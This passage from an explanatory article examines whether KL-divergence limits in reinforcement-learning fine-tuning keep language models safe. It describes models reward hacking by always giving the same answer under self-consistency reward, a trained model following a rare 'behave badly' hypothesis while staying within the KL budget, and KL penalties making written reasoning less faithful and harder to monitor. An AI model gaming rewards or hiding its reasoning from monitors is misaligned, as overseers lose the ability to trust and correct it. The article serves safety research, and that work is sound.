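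Longer tasks also need more KL. In the earlier 50-step example, raising accuracy from 80% to 99% at each step takes at least 9 nats over the whole response. To complete a 5,000-step task equally often, the model needs 99.99% accuracy at each step and at least 1,100 nats. A limit of 20 nats per response would be ample for the first task but would keep the model from reaching the same success rate on the second.

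Raising the budget to 1,100 nats solves that problem but removes most of the protection, because the new budget is about 80 times the 13.8 nats needed for a one-in-a-million misbehaviour.

A developer could instead cap the divergence at every token, so that a model couldn't concentrate all of its allowed divergence on one token. A cap of about 0.5 nats lets a token's probability rise from 10% to 50% but not from 0.1% to 50%. However, an unwanted action can consist of several tokens that are each fairly likely. An action that takes six tokens at 10% each starts with a probability of one in a million, and the cap allows that to rise to 1.6%. The cap would also block some useful changes, since leaving the least likely tokens out of training hurt performance in the Qwen Pilot team's experiment.

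The change that raises reward with the smallest increase in KL may be undesirable. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without an answer key, in which a model earns reward when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own answers. The model can earn this reward by reasoning better or by always giving the same final answer. Better reasoning changes many more tokens than a fixed answer does, so the paper argues that a per-token KL penalty favours the fixed answer. A reliable answer key removes this shortcut, but the same problem can arise wherever a checker accepts something easier than the intended work.

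*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* makes a more general argument against relying on KL limits. Suppose a base model predicts what a trusted person would do by weighing many hypotheses about that person, as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. One hypothesis, with a weight of one in a million, is that the person will behave badly from now on. The base model then gives any sequence of actions at least a millionth of the probability that this hypothesis gives it. A trained model that follows the hypothesis exactly therefore has a KL divergence from the base model of at most 13.8 nats, however long it continues. In an unfamiliar situation, the base model has little evidence against such hypotheses, so they can keep enough weight for a trained model to follow them with only a small KL divergence.

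The paper proves a version of this result with algorithmic information theory, which measures how simple a hypothesis is by the length of the shortest program that describes it. It also reports an experiment in which fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning gave evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, though current systems are described as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Real language models are also only rough approximations of a Bayesian predictor. The paper proposes instead ruling out actions that the trusted person might not take, which is much stricter than ruling out actions the person would never take. That would probably reduce capability more, since a useful new solution is often something the person might not have done.

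UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found that KL penalties can also make a model's written reasoning a less faithful account of what it does, which makes the model harder to monitor.

The evidence on capability loss and the evidence on safety thus come from different limits. The coefficients that lower maths scores by about a point allow hundreds of nats of divergence, and the one that kept a model close to its base also stopped it from improving. An experiment that could inform policy would train agents on long tasks under several fixed maximum distances from the same base model, then measure both their success and how often they misbehave when the reward favours it.
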